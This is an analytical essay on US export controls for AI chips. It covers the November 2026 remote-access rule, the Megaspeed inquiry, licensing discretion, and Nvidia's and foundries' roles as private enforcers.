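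That position was reasonable when most rented computing was office software. It fit poorly with a policy meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI, because training depends on using the chips, wherever they are.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of this gap. It requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" access. Renting out computing remains outside export law in principle, and BIS has not declared it an export. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not overturn it.

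The requirement applies worldwide and covers customers from any arms-embargoed country or Macau, although China is plainly the target. Significant access means more than 12,000,000 TPP, either in one data centre or across "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system. BIS will review applications case by case. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips to recommend products or videos, because BIS considers this less of a threat.

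The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for a local bank and now wants to rent them to Alibaba, the change of use requires a licence, even if the present owner had nothing to do with the original import. A data centre that was already serving such customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future purchases. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

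The new control also has no de minimis exemption. US export law usually does not cover a foreign-made product if American components make up only a small part of its value, up to 25 per cent for most destinations. The new control still covers an American chip built into a foreign server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

A second part of the rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that all five carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

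Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this second licence, provided the exporter reports the shipments. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Singapore while local operators apply for permission. The exemption covers only the five-country licence, so an American company's data centre there must still follow the limit on Chinese customers. Even so, it favours the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. A Malaysian start-up that wants chips quickly now has a reason to rent from Amazon instead of a Malaysian owner. The only apparent way this helps keep chips from China, the stated purpose, is that BIS finds Amazon easier to supervise.

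This is one place where controls have created power and not just moved it. Before November, a Singaporean company could lawfully rent a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese one without asking anybody in Washington. Now a BIS official can refuse. The rule also brings information with it: operators have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and exporters have to report on American-owned sites. (Treasury and the National Security Council, and not BIS, wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release.)

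### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A limit of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations. US rules count without this shortcut, which leaves about 990 trillion. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800 per chip. As a rough check, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for sales to China that could include Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. At 21,000 TPP each, the limit would be 571 chips, so 760 is plausible.

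The same conversion makes the older thresholds easier to compare.

| What the figure is for | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A single data-centre chip on the control list | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| Access for Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence, November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | about 760 |
| Yearly purchases by one buyer under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
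| Purchases above which an allied buyer's certificate had to go to BIS, Diffusion Rule | 253,000,000 | about 16,000 |
| Quota for a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027, Diffusion Rule | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |

A cluster of 760 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold, if it ran perfectly, and probably about a year in practice. OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. So the limit leaves room for research and for running models on a modest scale, but not for training models near the frontier.

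The limit will become tighter without any amendment as chips get faster. Based on Nvidia's published training speed, a rack of 72 Rubin processors has roughly 10 million TPP, so one rack is under the limit and two are well over it. Reaching the same limit with H100s would take enough of them to fill a small data-centre hall.

How BIS adds up computing capacity across sites may matter as much as the threshold itself. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS could treat them as one, and to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP at each of several unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of an existing model. BIS wants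 to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, so this looks like a gap in the rules.

### Whose law applies

A state's authority to make law usually rests on territory or nationality. The United States can regulate what happens within its borders and what Americans do abroad, but a Taiwanese foundry's sale to a Chinese company falls into neither category. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States instead bases its authority on the US origin of the technology, a basis that other governments have disputed for decades.

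The best-known dispute began in June 1982, when the Reagan administration extended US export controls to equipment that European companies made under American licences. It was trying to stop a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to western Europe. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so the use of American technology in a French compressor gave the US no authority over the French company selling it. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls in November.

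Defenders of the American position have some good replies. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but left states wide freedom to make laws about events abroad. BIS attaches conditions to American technology without sending police to Taiwan to enforce them, and a foundry that rejects the conditions may use other technology. Governments also have broad latitude on national security. When China brought a complaint about the chip controls to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the right forum for national security issues.

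The argument that the US may set conditions on the use of its machines would be stronger if those conditions had been part of the sale. TSMC had bought many of its American machines years before BIS decided in 2020 that they could not be used for Huawei, so it can hardly have agreed to that restriction at the time. Nor can a foundry switch to other tools if no one else makes them. In 1982 the French company Alsthom could make the crucial turbine parts itself, which is partly why France could defy Washington. A foundry that defied BIS today could lose spare parts and servicing for machines it cannot replace. The US can enforce the rule without entering Taiwan because it controls a chokepoint, and the rule extends that control from the machines to every advanced chip they make.

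Governments that object can pass a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to comply with another country's law. The EU has had one since 1996, which covers certain American sanctions, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, but not chip controls. It has also worked poorly. The EU added the renewed Iran sanctions to it in 2018, but European companies still left Iran, because most would rather risk a fine in Europe than lose the American market.

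China has more of the market power that such a law needs. Since January 2021 its Commerce Ministry has been able to prohibit compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out discriminatory measures against them. A week after BIS's Ascend guidance in May 2025, the ministry warned that anyone who implemented it might be breaking the sanctions law. A data-centre owner with customers in both countries could therefore break US rules by using Ascend chips and Chinese law by removing them. The ministry threatened countermeasures again on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

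China has also copied the method. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese rare-earth technology, though it suspended the requirement for a year under a truce with the United States. American officials had called the Chinese rule an overreach. It is hard to find a principle that permits the American rules and forbids the Chinese one, except one based on which country is making the rule.

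The American case for the November rule is mostly practical. BIS calls it a logical extension of the existing controls, because a Chinese company that may not buy the chips should not be able to use thousands of them in another country. The military and intelligence uses that worry BIS do not depend on where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the United States was closing loopholes China had exploited "for years". This is a fair answer to whether the old rule made sense, but it doesn't address whether Washington may decide for Malaysia.

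### Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil

The five listed countries had no vote on the rule and no chance to comment before it took effect. They can send comments until 19 January 2027, as any company can. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, so the rule puts pressure on governments as well as businesses.

Singapore's public response accepted the American premise. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported that the government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government was also talking to the US authorities about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which amounted to asking for a better place in the system. This may well be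 sensible for a small trading state, but it also shows how a country bargains when the other side controls the supply.

Brazil has been more wary. President Lula's government was assessing the effects of the restriction, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own criteria, though it is not an embargo, and that it could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that Brazil has been courting with incentives. A public supercomputer is the sort of project a country undertakes to depend less on foreign companies, but Brazil now needs US permission to import the chips for it, while an American cloud company building nearby does not.

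Brazil also has a case close to the rule's actual target. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a data centre project in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* uses the project to explain why Washington wants to know who is using chips installed in Brazil. Brazil hoped to sell computing to the world, but under the November rule its operators have to check where their customers come from.

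Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 per cent, or about RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The Malaysian government told data centres to comply with the American rules two days after the US announced them (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

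On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in both countries over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services. The US blacklist restricts the supply of goods under US export law. That restriction does not obviously cover leasing space, so Malaysia's instruction was arguably broader.

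Malaysia gave its own reasons, including that it did not want to become a channel for evading export controls, and it may have wanted Megaspeed out regardless. Investment may have been another reason, since the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the same nine months, at about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each contributed around RM38 billion. Mustaffa quotes a property consultant in Johor who says that investors have become more selective but have not left, and that projects relying on Chinese customers may struggle to find funding. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project thinks that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-East Asia may never be built. Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for Chinese clients in advance, expecting the profit to outweigh any penalty for not using it.

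## Discretion, bargaining and capture in the licensing state

Most American chip rules require a licence instead of banning sales outright, so officials decide whether to allow each sale, and they can change their minds. Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China in March 2025, could not in April, and by July had been promised licences. How much power chip controls give the US government therefore depends on how officials make these decisions and whether anyone outside the government can make officials justify them.

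### Who decides, and who can object

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department administers these controls through BIS, which Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler runs. When a company applies for a licence, BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, a Commerce official who chairs a joint committee decides. A department that objects can take the dispute to more senior committees and finally to the President.

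A separate body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which companies go on the Entity List. The same four departments sit on it, and the Treasury joins where appropriate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal.

The US government mostly doesn't answer to courts on export control, which weakens one reason to prefer a government to Nvidia as a gatekeeper. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most US agencies to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and defend the final decision if sued. A judge can strike down a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from nearly all of this. BIS relied on it in January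 2026 to change its policy on chip sales to China without asking for comments first.

The exemption can decide a case. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a company tied to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The listing came under a different law, so the Administrative Procedure Act applied. Xiaomi sued, and a federal judge found the department's evidence flimsy (it included an award a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's founder). By May the department had agreed to drop the listing.

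Esquel, a Hong Kong shirt manufacturer, did worse. In 2020 BIS put the company's Xinjiang subsidiary on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, which Esquel denied. Esquel could not use the Administrative Procedure Act, so it argued that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or outside the powers Congress gave it. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing while the case went on, because such a claim succeeds only if the agency clearly breached a specific command in the statute. The court did not have to consider whether Esquel had used forced labour.

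Companies can still bring constitutional claims, although foreign companies with no presence in the United States rarely can. Anyone BIS wants to fine gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, and anyone prosecutors charge gets a trial. A company applying for a licence has much less protection. If BIS refuses, the company can appeal to the Under Secretary, who runs BIS. The Act also keeps licence applications confidential, so the public rarely learns what BIS decided or why.

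### The price of a licence

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fit within the limits BIS had set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence anyway, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

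Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers had begun to run short of after China restricted exports. Officials also argued on policy grounds that Chinese developers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, but that argument was equally strong in April.

In August Trump agreed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would get the licences in return for paying the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. Later that month Nvidia told its investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had not published any regulation requiring it. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so the arrangement raised little money.

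Its legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Supreme Court has enforced the constitutional ban fairly strictly, striking down charges on exports in 1996 and 1998. In both cases, though, an exporter had sued to get its money back. Nvidia had little reason to sue if it would rather pay 15 per cent than lose the market. It is not clear that anyone else would have had standing, the personal stake that a US court requires to hear a case.

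The payment also gave the government a financial interest in sales that it had to police, worth $1.5 billion on $10 billion of chips at 15 per cent. It did not make the H20 any safer to sell to China, and if the chip was already safe, there was no security reason to charge for it. One could argue that the risk was small enough to accept at a price, as governments do with many other risks, but then Congress should probably have set the price.

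In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Under its January 2026 rule, BIS considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
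- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that companies under US restrictions cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory, based in the United States, will test each shipment there before it leaves.

The volume cap limits Nvidia's H200 shipments to China to half the number it has shipped to American customers, so China gets at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips.

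The condition about American customers gives BIS wide discretion. When TSMC has no spare capacity on its most advanced lines, almost any chip made for China uses capacity that a customer in the United States might want, so BIS could refuse nearly any application on this ground. It could also accept the exporter's figures, which it may check "using any methods it deems appropriate".

Customer screening gives BIS information as well as control. The application must list remote users in eight countries and territories, including China. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s would therefore have to let the US government know who its Chinese customers are. In Farrell and Newman's terms, BIS is using the chokepoint effect to obtain the panopticon effect.

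The testing requirement helps the government collect its share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse direct shipments from Taiwan to China. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, have a laboratory test a sample, and export them from there. In the same week as the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those that stay in American data centres. Testing does show whether the chips are as slow as the exporter claims, but a laboratory in Taiwan could have done it.

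### A rule in suspension

A company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary that isn't listed. On 30 September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically covers any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a distributor and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers the distributor.

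In November 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year following trade talks with China, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls. BIS wrote that it would continue to evaluate the national security interests during the suspension. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but days earlier BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension and confirms that officials had not yet considered the public's comments on the original rule.

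The reason is probably the trade truce between the two governments, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of it. On the day BIS published the extension, China prolonged its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese ministry said this carried out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

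A truce does not make it harder for a subsidiary to pass chips to its parent. In September 2025 BIS considered this risk serious enough to act without waiting for public comments, and it has since tolerated the risk for more than a year in exchange for rare earths. That may have been a good trade, since American weapons need rare earths too. But export controls are usually exempted from ordinary review on the grounds that judges are badly placed to assess threats to national security, and that justification is weaker when officials are bargaining over magnets.

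The truce may have affected the Entity List more broadly. Commerce added Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, the first addition since October 2025, according to a Reuters count cited by Faisal (2026) in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. It's hard to believe that no company warranted listing in those 13 months. Officials may have held back to protect the talks, although the count alone can't prove it.

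### The Megaspeed inquiry

Regulatory capture, an idea George Stigler made famous in 1971, occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, is the best current test of whether this has happened in chip controls, because it was one of Nvidia's largest buyers. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

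According to a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November, BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 BIS investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

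Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett reported in the New York Times on 9 November that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the BIS agents on the Megaspeed case in August 2025, writing that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about it. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials still thought that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the report in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* and notes that she could not verify it independently.

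The two departments wrote that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not identify any error or mention Teter's emails or a pause. In their account, the transfer simply followed the June visit. 吳 (2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*) reads this account as a rebuttal of the claim that Nvidia's contact had interrupted the inquiry. A Commerce official has separately denied that senior officials told investigators to share information with Nvidia or to interfere, according to 黃 (2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*).

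Both versions fit the known dates, and Kessler may have behaved impeccably. But if the newspaper's account is right, Nvidia's lawyer could use the name of the head of BIS when approaching the agents, in a case where Nvidia was a witness and had sold the chips. A small importer in Johor would be unlikely to manage that. The contact could also have slowed the inquiry unintentionally, because investigators had to worry about how it would look in court.

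The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to explain. Listing a company takes much less proof than prosecuting it. The committee cited a "significant risk" of diversion and, as Bot Mutiny points out, did not find that any had occurred. BIS was suspicious enough to send agents to Megaspeed's offices in June 2025, yet the listing came 17 months later, after criticism from members of Congress and administration officials. Prosecutors sometimes ask regulators to hold off so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the visit. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed limited the damage, although other companies could still supply it.

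Other members of the administration have done little to defend the delay. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Commerce maintains that it enforced its rules aggressively and by the book. By 1 December nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed.

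Singapore's authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the Home Affairs Ministry said on 12 November 2026 that the United States had given little help. The two governments agreed that week to keep talking. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming", as the journalist Wong (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore is nonetheless helping to design a mechanism for the United States to enforce its export controls there. Exporters, cloud companies and foreign governments all send information to Washington, and governments that need some of that information for their own purposes have to request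 it.

Megaspeed's listing was one of several quick changes that month. On 15 November BIS released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the first policy response to the affair. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, but BIS openly credited this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other departments may have taken the decision away from Commerce, which would be a check of sorts, or BIS may have wanted to avoid blame from chipmakers. Either way, the officials who sign the rule and receive the comments did not write it.

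Nvidia also set up an export control committee, and its existing trade compliance team now reports to it (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). How much this changes depends on whether the committee can refuse a sale that the chief executive wants. Huang had resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board at first ruled out a return. It reinstated him on 23 November, hours before the listing, after Trump had publicly called for it and senior officials had given the board their views. Nvidia needs licences from the same government, so its directors had reason to listen. Critics who worry only about Nvidia's influence over BIS may be overlooking the government's influence over Nvidia.

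### The case for leaving officials free to decide

Officials have good reasons to want this freedom. Chip design moves faster than ordinary rulemaking, and a fixed threshold encourages companies to build a chip just below it, as Nvidia did after October 2022. If BIS had to publish each proposal and wait several months for comments, buyers could stockpile in the meantime. The November rule took effect four days after its release. Some of the evidence is also secret. Case-by-case review lets officials approve a harmless sale that a blanket ban would stop.

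Bargaining can also be defended. When China restricted magnet exports in 2025, the United States could quickly offer something China wanted. A President who needed an act of Congress to release the H20 chip would have had less to bargain with. Allies and American companies also benefited when magnet exports resumed.

The enforcement record also doesn't look like that of an agency that Nvidia controls. The two departments report 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the present administration. In March prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of Super Micro, an important Nvidia partner, and two others, alleging that they had routed about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. These figures don't show how many cases officials dropped, but a captured agency would probably have avoided the Super Micro case.

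Congress and the press exposed problems. Three Republican committee chairs in the House, John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, had asked Huang to a closed briefing on 4 November, before the New York Times reported on Teter's emails. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees then opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats want to know, among other things, whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the Megaspeed inquiry. By 1 December Huang was facing questions from Congress. Within two weeks of the newspaper's story, the government had published its account of the case, tightened its rules and blacklisted Megaspeed.

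This check worked, but slowly and partly by luck. The emails came to light 15 months after Teter reportedly sent them, because officials leaked them and a scandal about a famous executive had drawn reporters to the company. A routine licence refusal attracts no such attention. BIS had the power to act quickly, but Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years before it used that power to stop them. The Malaysian or Brazilian companies that its rules affect most also have no representative in Congress.

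Courts can review how national security decisions are made without making the decisions themselves. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but the court did not review the President's judgement about the threat. A similar requirement for export licences would slow BIS only a little, since a rule could take effect at once and the hearing could follow. Ralls won because it had property in the United States, which the Constitution protects. A data-centre owner in Johor would need Congress to grant the same right by statute.

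## Chipmakers and foundries as private enforcers

A dominant chip seller can govern its buyers by choosing who gets scarce chips, putting conditions in contracts, and building limits into the hardware. Export law requires some of Nvidia's controls, and the rest are company policy. A data-centre owner in Johor can read a BIS rule and comment on it, but Nvidia reportedly gave one of its most important rules for that owner only by word of mouth.

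### Who gets the chips

When demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds what TSMC can make, Nvidia decides the order in which customers receive them, and outsiders can't see the queue. In early 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip designer Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia's customers feared longer waits if Nvidia learned they were talking to a competitor. Nvidia responded to antitrust questions later that year by saying that it wins on merit and customers can choose what suits them. Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia delayed an order for this reason. A customer who suspected a deliberate delay would struggle to prove it, because a late delivery looks the same whatever caused it.

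Nvidia can also refuse a buyer outright, as it did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS requires Nvidia to put American orders ahead of H200 sales to China, but depends largely on Nvidia's account of its own order book.

Many smaller cloud companies lack the money to join the queue without help. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for these companies. Nvidia guaranteed $6.3 billion of capacity at CoreWeave in September 2025, and has since let start-ups pay later for compute and assembled a $500 billion financing platform with six large financial institutions, according to TNW's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). It also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing infrastructure. These sums measure different things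 and may overlap, so they can't be added together. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia has no legal mandate and no duty to publish its lending terms, yet its financing gives it a say in which cloud companies exist.

### The AI Compute Partnership

Nvidia announced its most ambitious arrangement of this kind, the AI Compute Partnership, on 1 July 2026. Banks may refuse to lend a small cloud company money for chips because it might never find enough customers. Nvidia promises to rent whatever capacity the company cannot sell, so the company can borrow. In return, Nvidia takes a share of what the chips earn, on top of their purchase price. It has not disclosed the percentages.

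The first two partners were Sharon AI, an Australian operator that signed for up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Firmus, which took up to 170,000. Firmus expected customers to commit $25 billion to $30 billion over the first six years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* puts Nvidia's commitments under the programme at $36 billion.

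On 27 August the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had paused some of its AI cloud financing deals. Nvidia had told some partners that they could lease the chips only to customers it approved, and it preferred several smaller AI firms to one large tenant. Some partners replied that choosing customers was their own business, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). Nvidia employees worried about how much control the company would have over its customers and about attracting antitrust scrutiny.

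Nvidia denied the pause the next day, saying that the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The newspaper had reported a halt to some transactions, not the end of the programme, so this does not really contradict it. Nvidia did not address the condition about approved customers.

That condition has an innocent explanation. As guarantor, Nvidia would have to pay if the capacity stood empty, so it had reason to care who the tenants were, and ten small tenants are less likely to leave all at once than a single large one. But small AI firms also suit Nvidia because they can't design their own chips or bargain hard over price. The preference might have been good for competition among AI developers, but Nvidia would still have been choosing which of them got compute.

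Export law did not require any of this. It forbids sales to certain customers, and sellers are expected to find out who their customers are, but Nvidia does not have to approve the customers the law permits. The legal duty still makes Nvidia's commercial demand easier to impose, because a cloud company that already has to show Nvidia its customer list for compliance has less room to refuse when Nvidia wants to choose among those customers.

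The antitrust worry was reasonable. US law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate. Restricting whom a buyer may then serve carries more legal risk. In 1967 the court ruled that the bicycle maker Schwinn could not restrict resale by distributors who already owned the bicycles. It dropped that strict rule in 1977, and judges now weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A seller with about 90 per cent of the market for AI GPUs would find that test much harder to pass than a small seller would. When TNW wrote about the programme, no regulator had opened an inquiry.

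### The 49 per cent limit

On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies (summarised in Stan 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia had never imposed one like it. Its sales force and regional teams passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

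No export rule required such a limit on that date. BIS had long treated renting out computing capacity as outside export law, although in May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could need a licence if the seller knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese military or intelligence purposes. That warning gave no basis for a 49 per cent limit. The figure keeps Chinese customers in the minority, which is easy to explain to politicians, and three House committee chairs had asked Jensen Huang to a briefing on 4 November. Nvidia may have hoped to prevent something stricter.

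BIS's stricter rule took effect on 19 November. The legal limit is an absolute amount, 12 million TPP or about 760 H100s, while Nvidia's is a share. If the share is counted in chips, Nvidia would stop an operator with 1,000 H100s at 490, although the operator could lawfully rent 760 to Chinese companies without a licence. An operator with 10,000 would reach the legal limit at 760, long before Nvidia's 4,900. The two limits are equal for an operator with about 1,550 H100s, so Nvidia's now matters mostly to small operators. It can also matter to an operator with several unconnected sites, because BIS counts each site or linked group separately while Nvidia reportedly looks at the company's services as a whole. The reported version of Nvidia's limit also does not include BIS's exemption for recommender systems.

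An operator can apply for a licence to exceed BIS's limit, but to exceed Nvidia's it has to persuade a sales representative, with no written rule to cite. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction to the threshold: "It will definitely hurt business."

Limiting sales more than US law requires also exposes Nvidia to antitrust action in China. When Chinese regulators approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, they required Nvidia to keep supplying China on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and in September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that it had broken China's antitrust law. Nvidia can defend refusing certain sales by pointing to US law, but it would not have that defense for a limit it chose itself, which may be one reason for not writing the limit down. Asked about the report, a Chinese foreign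 ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of it and hoped for "non-discriminatory" treatment of companies from every country.

### What a foundry has to assume

Foundries have less freedom than Nvidia because BIS has specified their enforcement role in detail. A foundry makes what its customer has designed and may not know how fast the finished chip will be, which is the problem BIS wanted to solve. In October 2024 TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei had apparently obtained it through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied dealing with Huawei.

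Before 2025, a foundry was supposed to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. When BIS replaced this guidance, it explained that some chips below that number were fast enough to need a licence. A designer could also order pieces under the limit and have a packaging company combine them. Two pieces with 40 billion transistors each would together have as many as an H100. The foundry often couldn't check, since its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file.

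The foundry due diligence rule, in force since January 2025, therefore starts by assuming the worst. It covers logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything finer. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, notes that BIS presumes these are restricted chips for data centres. The foundry needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption, for which the original rule gave three ways:

- a designer that BIS has "approved" or that counts as "authorised" attests that the chip's performance is below the limit;
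- the foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- a packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same.

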